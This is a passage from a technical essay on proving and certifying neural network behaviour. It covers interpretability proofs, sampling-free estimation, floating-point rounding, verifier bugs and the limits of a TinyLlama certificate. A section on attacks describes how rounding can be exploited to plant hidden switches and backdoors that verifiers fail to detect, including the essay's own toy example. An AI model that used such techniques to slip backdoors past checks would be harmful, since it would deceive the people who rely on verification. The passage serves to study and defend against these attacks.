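where x⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes x. For the right answer, the expression in brackets is the permutation that moves nothing. The 119 wrong answers give the other 119 permutations. Changing x and y therefore changes which wrong answer gets which score, but the scores themselves stay the same, and so does the margin. One run of the idealised model settles the margin for all 14,400 pairs.

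The checker also receives a file that assigns each hidden unit its place in the explanation. Whatever this file contains, the checker must never return a figure higher than the true accuracy. Otherwise, someone could get a high figure by writing it into the file.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Running every pair took 2.20 seconds per network and confirmed an average accuracy of 100%. The proof took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 50.4%. The bound was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest.

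When the researchers examined the failures, they found that many of the networks did not match the explanation. In some, a direction that should be the same for all hidden units varied between them. In others, some pairs of points had no unit. For the 55 networks with neither fault, the average bound was 91.7%. The researchers identified these faults by looking at networks that had failed, so the 91.7% average is not an independent test of the explanation. Still, examining a failed proof can help researchers find something they had missed.

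The saving of about a factor of three is modest, but it should grow with the number of permutations, because brute force takes time proportional to the cube of that number and the proof takes time proportional to its square.

The best proof that Wu and colleagues could construct from the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. Knowing that a unit treats a block of permutations alike doesn't determine what values it gives to each block or how the units combine. The proof has to assume the worst case for both, and the distance then exceeds the margin.

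Stander and colleagues had supported their coset explanation with causal interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the explanation could not hold, and the results still favored it. The success of such interventions therefore gave the explanation little support, although their failure could have been strong evidence against it.

### A hidden layer that adds up rectangles

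The established account of modular addition had a similar gap. Nanda and colleagues described an algorithm based on cosines but did not explain how the ReLU units produce the scores it requires. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip and colleagues explain this step as numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each ReLU unit supplies one rectangle, and the cosine formula gives the exact area.

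This account makes it possible to bound the error in step 3, because the error from using rectangles depends on their number and spacing, which one can read from the weights. Wu and colleagues report that they can therefore compute error bounds in linear time, while the number of input pairs grows with the square of p. They also suspect that some of their failed networks approximate a sum in this way, with fewer hidden units than the complete circuit requires.

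### What a tight or loose bound tells us

A bound is evidence for an explanation when it is tight and takes little compute to verify. Tightness alone is not enough, since brute force gives a perfect bound with no explanation. A checker can skip most of the inputs and still guarantee high accuracy only if the regularities it relies on are in the weights. A vague explanation gives a loose bound, because the proof must assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves unspecified. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science, and consider compact proofs promising because they take many of these criteria into account.

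A loose bound is much harder to interpret. The mean+diff trick raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% for the same networks and explanation. A better limit on the error in the direct path raised another bound from almost zero to 63.3%. Before those improvements, a reader who judged the explanation by its bounds would have wrongly rejected it.

The same doubt applies to the 0% for cosets. It is a fair measure of how little one can prove from the coset account so far, which is a poor guide to how much of the account is true. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, and that turning an informal explanation into a proof is itself an informal step. They also prove that a unit's weights fit their own account if and only if they fit both older descriptions. The older accounts were therefore right about individual units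 but didn't explain how the units work together.

### From accuracy to a match

These theorems are about whether the network does its task rather than whether it matches its explanation, but the two are equivalent when the explanation always gives the right answer. The explanation "the largest of the four numbers" is always right, so a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% also guarantees that the network's top answer matches the explanation's on at least 95.3% of sequences.

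If the explanation also makes mistakes, the guarantee weakens. Suppose the network is right on at least 95% of inputs and the explanation on at least 98%. They must then agree on at least 95% + 98% − 100% = 93% of inputs. They may also agree on inputs where both are wrong, but we can't count those from accuracy bounds alone. Replacing the right answer with the idealised model's own top answer in steps 2 to 4 avoids this loss. Every input on which the margin exceeds the distance is then a proven match, whether or not the answer is right.

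The calculation also identifies which inputs it certifies, which is more useful than the percentage. In the two-input network, the proof establishes a match on every pair with an excess of at most 62, and the remaining pairs can be checked by running the network on each one. For the four-number transformer, the cubic proof leaves an average of about 787,000 of the 16.8 million sequences uncertified, less than a twentieth. Running the transformer on those would settle the claim for the whole domain.

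The theorem concerns the network's outputs, so it does not establish that the internal steps agree with the explanation. If the weights are close to those of an idealised model, that is good evidence that the mechanism is similar, but not proof.

### Estimates instead of worst cases

Gross and colleagues suggest that estimating what typically happens, instead of what happens in the worst case, may be one way to avoid compounding errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, works mainly on this approach.

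For the two-input network, multiplying the average excess of 10.66 by 0.008 gives the average gap of 0.085 without running the network. This calculation does not reveal the failure at (63, 0).

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from the network's structure instead of from examples. Suppose the known structure of a network with n-bit inputs suggests an average output of 0, but 100 trial inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, since nothing in the known structure connects those 100 inputs to the others.

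The reason for that caution becomes clear when the event of interest is rare. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, it has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one such failure by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the probabilities of the three conditions separately takes about three million.

ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, that makes a mechanistic estimate at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The explanation has to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that it can't merely contain the answer. Its purpose is to support accurate estimates, so it doesn't have to be readable by humans, unlike a three-line program that an engineer might approve.

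The clearest success so far is on untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of such networks. Its method describes the distribution of the activations with a limited set of statistics, starting with averages and covariances, and updates them layer by layer. For example, if the input to a ReLU follows a standard normal distribution, the ReLU's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, which can be calculated without sampling. Higher-order statistics, called cumulants, measure how far each layer's distribution departs from a normal distribution.

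With 256 units per layer and the same amount of computation as sampling, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error for two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth for four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. They did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, one version estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 to within 30%, where sampling would usually have found no cases.

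The theoretical guarantee bounds the average error over random weights, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular network. It also doesn't cover trained networks, whose weights are far from random. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues suggest separating trained weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this to future work. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks.

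Even a good estimate is not a certificate, because it will be wrong if the unexplained errors happen to line up against the right answer, and the calculation may not reveal this. ARC accepts this because it has a different aim. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC hopes to detect a model that behaves well on every training input but would behave badly on other inputs. A reliable estimate of a tiny probability would be valuable for that purpose even without a proof.

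### Complete explanations of larger models

Researchers can most easily judge how far they are from completely explaining a large model by looking at small ones. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. Several take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has ten weights and takes two numbers as input. The difference between its two scores is linear in each of six regions of the input plane. In four regions, the signs and sizes of the coefficients rule out any error. In the other two, the coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048, which leaves a sliver of inputs that the network gets wrong. The sliver covers about one input in 2π × 2,048, or one in 13,000, which is close to the error rate that ARC measured. A few operations were enough to produce an estimate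 that would otherwise take tens of thousands of samples.

ARC believes that it more or less fully understands a network with 32 weights. The next one it studied closely has 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Some of its 16 hidden units have simple formulas. One approximately equals the largest positive number read before the latest one, and the derivation uses the same identity as for the two-input network, ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. But most of the other units have denser connections, and the small errors in each formula add up. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling at estimating this network's accuracy. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described such models as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

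Researchers failed on the recurrent network, which has only 432 weights, though Gross and colleagues obtained a good proof for a transformer with 8,320. One reason is that the recurrent network applies its weights ten times in a row, so errors can compound far more than in the single-layer transformer. ARC's standard is also stricter. A thousand random sequences would estimate the transformer's accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point, while the cubic proof is off by more than four points.

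Scaling up also takes labour, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing each proof by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. One response is to derive the proof from a crosscoder, a second network trained to represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features. Any part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reproduce adds to the distance in step 3.

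Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from complete explanations. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct uses. Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim chiefly to understand a network's mechanisms in full, but now concentrates more on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the team wants tools now that can monitor internal activations.

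Cammarata is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that most individual neurons are understandable in models with up to trillions of weights. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of a well-known image model. After ordinary improvements to its architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the general claim as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, it would remove one serious obstacle but would not by itself supply a proof. Several hidden units in the 432-weight network already have explicit formulas, which are more precise than any label, but nobody has yet used them to produce a competitive estimate of how often the network is right.

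## Whether the proof holds for the network that runs

Most of the proofs so far treat a network as a formula in exact arithmetic, but computers run networks in rounded arithmetic, inside larger programs, and sometimes on inputs that the proof does not cover. A correct proof about the formula can therefore fail to hold for the network in use.

### The order of addition

A float32 number has 24 significant binary digits. The format can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but only every second one just above that. As a result, a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Take 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216:

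- From left to right, the first two numbers add up to 16,777,217, which float32 cannot hold. The sum rounds back to 16,777,216, and adding the third number gives 0.
- If the two large numbers come first, they cancel, and adding 1 gives 1.

Each unit in a network adds many products, and the software and hardware determine the order. The same weights and input can give different outputs on two machines, or in two runs on one machine. *TAO* (2025) attributes differences between runs to reordered sums, to software that merges several operations into one, and to changes in how a scheduler divides the work. Running every input on one machine therefore proves a match only for the order of addition in that run.

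Whether the proof holds also depends on the number format. Suppose the two-input network runs in float16, which has 11 significant binary digits, and every operation rounds to that format. The weight 0.992 becomes 0.9921875. On (63, 0), the product is about 62.508, and the nearest float16 number is 62.5. The pair (63, 1) also gives 62.5. For both pairs, the network's last step rounds a number exactly halfway between 62 and 63, so the answer depends on its rule for rounding halves.

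| Arithmetic | Halves round | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| exact | either way | (63, 0) |
| float32 | either way | (63, 0) |
| float16 | to the nearest even number | (63, 0) and (63, 1) |
| float16 | up | none |

In the last row, the explanation matches the network on all 4,096 pairs, although it is false in exact arithmetic.

### When rounding cannot change the answer

Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a condition under which the order of addition makes no difference. Every float32 number is a whole multiple of some power of two. For each unit, one can therefore express all the products and the added constant as whole numbers of equal steps. Let M be the sum of their sizes, ignoring signs:

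M = |w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + … + |b|, counted in steps

If M is at most 2²⁴ for every unit on every input in a finite domain, the float32 network gives the exact result whatever order it adds the terms in. Every partial sum is a whole number of steps no larger than M, and float32 represents all such numbers exactly, so no rounding occurs. The theorem also requires every operation to use float32 or a wider format, round to the nearest value, and avoid numbers too large or too small for the format.

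In the three-number example, M is 33,554,433, about twice the limit. In the two-input network with a weight of exactly 1, M is at most 126. If the weight is 0.992 instead, the theorem no longer applies, because the nearest float32 number to 0.992 is 8,321,499 steps of 2⁻²³ and M reaches about 528 million.

Most of the networks that a language model wrote for Bhattacharjee and colleagues meet the condition easily. Among those with a fixed input size, one of the routing networks for the 30 new specifications comes closest to the limit, with a largest M of about 2.1 million. For the maze network, M grows by at most 12 per step, so its guarantee ends at about 1.39 million steps.

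Other networks need a bound on the rounding error. Suppose a unit has n − 1 inputs with exact values h, and each input may already be wrong by up to e. Then

new error ≤ Σ |w| · e + γ · (Σ |w| · (|h| + e) + |b|), where γ ≈ n / 2²⁴

The first part carries earlier errors forward, and the second allows for rounding in this unit. If the distance from the exact output to the point where the answer changes is greater than the final error bound, the float32 answer matches the exact one, whatever the order of the additions. For the two-input network, the bound is about 0.000013, including the error in storing 0.992. Every output is at least 0.004 from the point where rounding switches to another whole number. All 4,096 verdicts therefore also hold in float32, including the failure at (63, 0).

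The bound can be much larger than the errors that occur. In exact arithmetic, the income-tax network is within 2.1 cents of the rate schedule. In float32, with additions done in any order, it is guaranteed to be within $1.90, although one run stayed within 18 cents at every whole-dollar income. Most of the $1.90 comes from a constant of −30 that another term cancels with +30, because the bound depends on the sizes of the terms before they cancel.

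Common ways to make networks faster break both guarantees. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list TF32 (a reduced-precision mode for matrix hardware), automatic conversion to 16-bit formats, "fast-math" settings that lower precision, and the Winograd and Fourier methods for convolutions, which use different intermediate values. In float16, their shortest-path network fails on the first edge. An edge of length 5 should give a closeness of 4,096 − 5 = 4,091, but float16 can represent only even numbers in that range. On a 40-cell corridor, the maze network first fails at 684 steps in float16 and at 88 steps in bfloat16, another 16-bit format.

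### Attacks on verified networks

Rounding errors are tiny, so in ordinary use they rarely change an answer. An attacker can look for inputs where they do. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked small image classifiers that the verifier MIPVerify had approved. MIPVerify is complete in theory, but its solver uses floating-point arithmetic. The attack has three steps:

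1. Dim an image until the verifier only just approves the ball of similar images around it.
2. Use the verifier to find the image in that ball with the smallest margin.
3. Make tiny random changes to that image, staying inside the ball, until rounding flips the network's answer.

They tried this on 64 images with five implementations of the same network operations, for 320 cases in total. In 82 cases, they found a misclassified image inside a ball that the verifier had approved. The Winograd implementation failed most often, in 32 of its 64 cases, compared with 8 to 18 for each of the others.

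CROWN, a verifier that uses bound propagation, did not approve any of the dimmed digit images that Jia and Rinard gave it. Its looser bounds left some room for rounding errors. But they could also construct a network on which CROWN was wrong. They warn that verifying a slightly larger ball of inputs than necessary does not guarantee a correct result either, because a network's designer can magnify rounding errors by any amount.

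Another attack from the same period exploited rounding inside the verifier. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network with a unit that adds a huge number, subtracts it and then adds 1. The running network follows that order and gets 1. MIPVerify's solver added the terms in a different order, lost the 1 to rounding and treated the unit as permanently off. The attack worked with all three solvers they tried, at every setting they tested.

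They then used the unit as a hidden switch in a classifier of handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network shifts its answer to the next digit. With the switch in place, small pixel changes could cause errors on 100% of test images, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same figure as without the switch.

Zombori and colleagues' defence is to change every weight at random by about one part in a billion. Ordinary accuracy stays the same, but the two huge numbers no longer cancel. In about half of cases, this permanently disables the switch. In one case where the switch still worked, the verifier then detected it on 98.3% of test images. They expect other numerical attacks to get around this defence.

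Verifiers that use bound propagation and account for their own rounding are immune to that second attack, but they can still verify a different network from the one that runs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the order of operations in deployment can also make a verifier's result wrong for the deployed network. An attack from 2025 uses a classifier that behaves well in full precision but flips its classes in one computing environment. The attack provably works against every sound verifier known to its designers, because the network that the verifier analyses does have the property.

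The three-number sum s = 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is enough to build such a network. We add ReLU(1 − s) to the output of the two-input network before it rounds. In exact arithmetic, s is 1 and the extra term is zero, so any proof about the original network still holds. When the sum is evaluated from left to right in float32, s is 0 and the extra term is 1. The network's answer is then one too high on 4,095 pairs and right only on (63, 0), where 63.496 rounds to 63.

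Jia and Rinard propose designing the network so that rounding cannot affect its results. They would restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, large enough that rounding each result to the nearest step removes any floating-point error. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) instead address how to include the machine's arithmetic in the proof. Such a proof depends on the implementation, and Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

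### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier can also give a wrong answer because of a programming mistake. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proving every query in a benchmark of image transformers. Nobody had a counterexample, but the organisers later found that the result was unsound because of problems in the use of an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes this case and a way to catch such mistakes.

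One benchmark for testing verifiers uses networks trained to give a wrong answer at a chosen point while resisting attacks everywhere else. The wrong answer leads by only a small margin, because a large one would make the point easier to find. The benchmark keeps one of these queries only if its planted counterexample works and a stronger attack fails to find any counterexample. A verifier that claims a proof for any query that remains must have a bug. The collection has 206 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, mixed with ordinary queries so that developers can't answer "counterexample" every time. It exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition included a version of it. A verifier that passes such a benchmark may still have bugs that none of the queries trigger.

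Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the constraints to within a small tolerance, so a true claim could be counted as false. For the two-input network on real numbers from 0 to 62, the unrounded gap is at most 0.496, so the claim that it stays below 0.5 is true. With a tolerance of 0.01, the pair (62, 0) would still count as a counterexample. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers now run every counterexample in one fixed version of the software and require its input to meet the constraints exactly. If the output misses the constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the result can't be used to penalise a tool that claims a proof. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a right one earns 10.

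### Proofs that a small program can check

A large verifier is too complex to prove correct, so Cordeiro and colleagues recommend that it produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. Only the checker has to be reliable.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form of such a proof. It is a tree that records how the verifier split the problem, and each leaf has a list of numbers showing that its case is impossible. For the claim that the gap stays below 0.5 on real numbers from 0 to 62, the tree has two leaves. In the case where x is at most y, a counterexample would need 0 ≥ 0.5. If x is above y, it would have to satisfy

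x ≤ 62, −y ≤ 0, and −0.008x + 0.008y ≤ −0.5

The proof supplies the multipliers 0.008, 0.008 and 1. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results cancels x and y and leaves 0 ≤ 0.496 − 0.5 = −0.004, which is false. The checker only has to confirm this arithmetic and make sure that the two cases cover every input, regardless of how the solver found the multipliers. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities like these has no solution.

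The checker has to avoid rounding too, so *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, recounts that Marabou gained a proof checker written in C++, which had no formal guarantee itself. Other researchers then wrote one in Imandra, a system for running programs and proving theorems about them, and proved it correct. This second checker was the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

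Most verifiers still don't produce such proofs, and many simplify the network before analysing it. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a two-part proof for those that simplify. One part shows that the property holds for the simplified network, and the other shows that the simplified network covers everything the original can do.

An exact checker removes the risk from rounding errors in the solver, but the theorem it checks is usually about the network in exact arithmetic. It would accept a proof for the two-input network with the extra term ReLU(1 − s). A separate argument, such as the limit on M, has to show that the result also holds for the float32 network.

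### A correct proof of the wrong claim

Even with perfect arithmetic, a certified network can still be wrong if its specification is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that an outdated tax schedule would pass as easily as the current one. The figures for their own tax network originally came from memory, so they compared all 14 thresholds and both standard deductions with the tax authority's announcement and found them correct. The specification is still narrower than "US income tax" because it follows the official rate schedule for 2024, whereas people with taxable incomes below $100,000 use a separate table.

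The domain can be wrong in the same way. An earlier test of the chess network used random placements of pieces, many of them illegal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the test on 100,132 legal positions before proving the network correct. The tax network's certificate covers incomes only up to $2 million. For single filers, the part of the network that selects the filing status begins to fail at $3,029,200, so the program that calls the network has to reject high incomes.

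Ambiguous file formats can also change what a tool verifies without anyone noticing. The older version of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own program to read it, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. The new version has a formal grammar and comes with shared software for reading it.

Most networks also depend on code that prepares their inputs and interprets their outputs. Komendantskaya separates three claims: that the network has some property, that the network with this code has the property people care about, and that the complete program is therefore safe. In the example of a car that keeps its distance from the one in front, the network takes distance and speed as scaled numbers between −1 and 1, but the safety rule uses physical units, so the proof has to include the conversion.

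A mistake in converting the inputs can leave a program outside what a correct proof covers. Suppose a program divides x and y by 63 before passing them to the two-input network, then multiplies the answer by 63. The network's last step now rounds a number between 0 and 1, so the program always answers 0 or 63. The proof is still correct, but it covers only whole-number inputs from 0 to 63, and the program now gives the network mostly fractions.

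### One certificate in detail

Certificates are harder to judge for language models, where a proof about every input is mostly infeasible. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) offers them for parts extracted from GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (about 1.1 billion weights) and Llama 3.2 (about 3 billion). A transformer is a stack of blocks, each made of attention and a small network. For each block, the method produces a replacement in an explicit format and a certificate that records how closely the replacement matches the block. Andric also used the proof-checking language Lean to prove a theorem about the whole model. Both the certificates and the theorem support weaker conclusions than they may at first seem to.

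The replacement has the same architecture as the original block, and the method copies the weights directly, so it is not an explanation in the sense of a simpler program. Andric acknowledges that the format doesn't make the weights understandable, and attributes the remaining differences to numerical effects between two implementations of the same calculation. These effects can add up. When Andric assembled TinyLlama from replaced blocks, its internal activations differed from the original's by up to 2.13.

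The certificates summarize measurements on very few inputs. The basic GPT-2 test used two prompts. The TinyLlama tests used four short prompts totaling 90 tokens, then ten harder ones totaling 251. A block passes if its output is within 0.01 of the original on at least 94% of tokens and if the tokens whose loss barely changes account for at least 90% of the original loss. A block can pass, then, with larger errors on up to 6% of the tested tokens. Anyone can use a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, to confirm that they have the same weights and then repeat the measurements, but this adds no information about other prompts.

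The theorem does cover every input, but it starts from assumptions that must also hold for every input. Suppose replacing block i never changes its output by more than εᵢ, and block j never magnifies a difference in its input by more than a factor Lⱼ. Then

total error ≤ Σ εᵢ · (product of Lⱼ over all later blocks)

Lean checked that the conclusion follows from these assumptions, but not that they hold for TinyLlama. Andric took each εᵢ from the largest error on the test prompts, and part of the calculation of Lⱼ holds only within a small region.

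Even if the assumptions were true, the bound would be too large to be useful. Andric calculated factors for five blocks, and they range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If each of the 21 blocks after the first had a factor of only 100,000, the first block's error of 0.002 would by itself add 2 × 10¹⁰² to the bound.

Andric says openly that the certificates are evidence only for the test data and that the global guarantee is conditional, but readers who see "certified" and "Lean" in the abstract may assume more. Because the weights are copies, a stronger claim might have been easier to prove. Comparing the two implementations operation by operation could show that they are equal in exact arithmetic, which would leave only the rounding errors to bound.

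### Questions to ask about a certificate

The answers for this certificate and the one for the calendar network show how much the word can cover.

| Question | Calendar network | TinyLlama blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does it cover? | all 292,194 dates from 1600 to 2399 | 4 prompts, or 10 in the harder test |
| What counts as a match? | the same weekday | small errors on most tokens |
| Which arithmetic does it cover? | float32, in any order of addition | the software used for the measurements |
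| Which numbers in the argument are only measurements? | none | the error of every block |
| Where does the specification come from? | the rules of the calendar | the original model |
| Is the explanation simpler than the network? | yes | no, it copies the weights |
| How can someone recheck it? | run every date, in 8 seconds | repeat the measurements and compare the hashes |
| What must the surrounding program do? | reject invalid dates | unspecified, since the certificate covers no new prompts |
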